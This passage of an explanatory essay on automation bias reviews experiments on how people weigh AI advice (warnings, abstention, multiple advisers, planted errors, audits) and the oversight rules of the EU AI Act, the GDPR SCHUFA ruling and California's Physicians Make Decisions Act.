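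Some participants also had to write a reply to the warning. Their compliance was not reliably lower than that of people who saw no warning. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed to judge the message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also measured compliance only where the chatbot was manipulating people, so the results can't show whether the warnings would have made people less likely to follow good advice too.

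*AI Watchdog* also cites research by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. An earlier study, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, suggests changing the form of the advice instead. Clinicians and lay people read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the caller's race and religion at random. Biased advice changed people's decisions when it recommended an action, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence.

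A lender's AI system could show the reviewer "recent missed payment" instead of "refuse", which leaves her to decide how much it matters. But she still needs to look at the file to find out whether the flag is wrong or irrelevant.

### A system that sometimes gives no advice

If a system withholds its recommendation, the reviewer has nothing to accept unchecked. Designers call this abstention and usually want it to happen when the system's answer is likely to be wrong. The benefit also depends on how people treat the advice they still receive.

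In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Participants answered first, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI's response to two of decisions three to six was "No advice available." The other participants always received advice. Everyone received a recommendation on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

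| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance. The rise in the first row came mainly from preventing a decline. Among self-rated experts whose first answers were poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, and went from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. The effect depended on how skilled people believed they were, and the researchers found no such pattern for actual accuracy.

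Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people, because they have to keep weighing it against their own view. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

The experiment does not measure overreliance, because the AI's advice was always good. If a real system's advice were wrong, making confident reviewers more receptive to it would do harm. The AI also abstained at random, although participants were told it gave advice when that would help. If a lender's system abstained on difficult files, the reviewer would learn which files needed her attention, but she might also conclude that every other file was safe to accept.

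### Advice for the cases people find hard

A system can also give a recommendation on every case but be designed to help most with those that people are likely to get wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people who decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted. The algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. A chart showed participants how role and type together determined who was a good applicant. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who used only the role or only the type could get at most 76% of decisions right.

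The first algorithm, designed for all applicants, recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. The second left engineers out of the calculation, because participants would probably hire them anyway. The two differed only on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but fewer than half of the non-engineers among them were. The second algorithm therefore recommended rejecting type E, which was wrong for engineers but usually right for the others. Two more algorithms made the same recommendations as these, except that they gave none for types B and C.

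| Recommendations | Right decisions | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Designed for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Designed for non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Designed for all, withheld for B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Designed for non-engineers, withheld for B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The second algorithm was no more accurate than the first on its own, and people overrode it more often. But they made better decisions with it because they tended to override it on the engineers and follow it otherwise. An employer that judged each algorithm by its own accuracy, or by how often managers agreed with it, would have had no reason to choose the second.

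Withholding advice did not improve on the second algorithm. The last version in the table was the best in theory, because a perfectly rational person using it would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions, but real participants got about a fifth of their decisions wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that complicated advice leads people to make more mistakes, though the difference between the last version and the second algorithm could be due to chance.

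The loan reviewer in the first section judged self-employed applicants better than the system did. A lender could apply the same idea by designing the system for salaried applicants only and telling her to use her own judgement for the self-employed. This would fail if she didn't know which applicants the system was designed for. McLaughlin and Spiess's participants had the chart in front of them and a reminder at each decision that the algorithm did not use the role. The researchers had also screened out about a third of people, who failed questions about how the task worked.

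### Several AI advisers

A second opinion might expose an error without any extra work by the reviewer. If three systems are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong on 2.7%. A unanimous answer is then right

$$\frac{0.343}{0.343+0.027} \approx 93\%$$

of the time. But if the three systems always make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous and still right only 70% of the time. Systems that learned from the same loan records may be closer to the second case.

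Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. They answered before and after seeing the advice. Accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs, compared with 70.6% with one. Accuracy on dating also rose by about four points, but accuracy on reoffending did not reliably improve. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

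The effect of three AIs depended on whether they agreed:

| | Two against one | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong** | | |
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |
| **Switched to a right answer when the majority was right** | | |
| Income | 46% | 90% |
| Reoffending | 31% | 54% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% |

A single dissenting AI made people more willing to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. Giving unanimous advice more weight makes sense if unanimity makes the answer more likely to be right. However, all the AIs in each task had learned from the same 500 past cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers. A loan reviewer who treated the AIs as independent would be counting the same evidence more than once, as the radiologists did when they counted one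 X-ray twice.

When five AIs split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Participants also had to read an explanation from every AI, so a lender using five systems instead of one would pay for four more explanations per file, possibly with no benefit.

### Planted errors and audits

A lender can test whether any of these procedures works by adding old files with known errors to the reviewer's queue. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

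Suppose the lender plants 40 files in which the bank statements contradict the application but the system recommends approval, and the reviewer overrides ten. Her estimated catch rate is 25%, though the true rate could plausibly range from about 14% to 40%. The lender should also plant files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

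Planted errors can also make it cheaper to motivate checking. In the earlier example of a $2 check that caught half of the system's errors, the reviewer needed a bonus of $2,000 per right decision once the error rate fell to 0.2%. If planted files raise the share of wrong recommendations in her queue to 5%, she catches an error in one of every 40 files she checks, so a bonus of $80 per error caught is enough, an average of $2 per file checked. She could not earn it by copying the system's answer, as some people did to collect the bonuses Holstein and colleagues offered for deciding alone. But the lender would also have to penalise wrong overrides, or she might override whenever she had the slightest doubt.

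The method has two weaknesses. If every planted error is an overstated salary, the reviewer will learn to check only salaries. If she sees far more errors than the system really makes, she may stop trusting its good recommendations, which would show up as a rise in wrong overrides on ordinary files.

An audit checks real decisions for errors instead. It should include recommendations the reviewer accepted, because any errors she missed are among them. Suppose she accepts 950 of 1,000 recommendations, and 15 of her 50 overrides correct an error. A second person then checks 200 of the accepted files, without seeing the recommendation or her decision, and finds errors in six. At that rate, the 950 would contain about 29 errors, so she would have caught about 15 of 44, or 34%. Because the sample contained only six errors, the true figure could plausibly be from about 20% to 54%.

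At ten minutes per file, the audit would take 33 hours. It would find only errors that are visible in the documents, but unlike repayment records, it would cover refusals as well as approvals.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have also tried to make human review more than a formality. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, filter job applications, evaluate job candidates, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk list doesn't mention the handling of private insurance claims.

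Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

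The Act originally applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original date applies to lenders unless that amendment was in force by August 2026.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Skitka's students knew that the aid could err, but they still followed most of its false prompts. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require a second reviewer for credit decisions, nor does it require a credit reviewer to decide before seeing the system's recommendation.

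Providers must test a high-risk system's accuracy, and their technical documentation must assess what oversight measures it needs. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it doesn't expressly require a lender to measure that share. A regulator could argue that reviewers who catch almost nothing are not providing effective oversight. Planting errors for reviewers to find, or running an audit, would give the regulator and the lender evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

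### When a score counts as the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid this restriction by having an employee make the final decision, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

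After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but would not disclose how it weighted her data. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

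The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this rule, the agency could say it made no decision, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Automated decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

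The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high agreement rate is relevant evidence but not conclusive, because a reviewer who reads every file and decides independently might refuse the same applicants as one who refuses every low scorer without opening the file. The judgment concerns the score's influence on the decision, so it doesn't require the lender to show that its reviewers catch errors.

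### A doctor's review of insurance refusals

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, sets a more specific rule for the health plans and insurers that the state regulates. An AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

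Doctors in Cigna's records spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is hardly enough time to consider all of that. But the rule sets no minimum time, and a doctor who opens every file can still miss the tool's mistakes.

The law requires insurers to review the tool's performance and outcomes periodically, and lets regulators inspect how they use it. Those reviews concern the tool's accuracy, and an insurer isn't required to find out how many of the tool's wrong recommendations its doctors catch. It could find out by having a second doctor re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the first doctor's decision.
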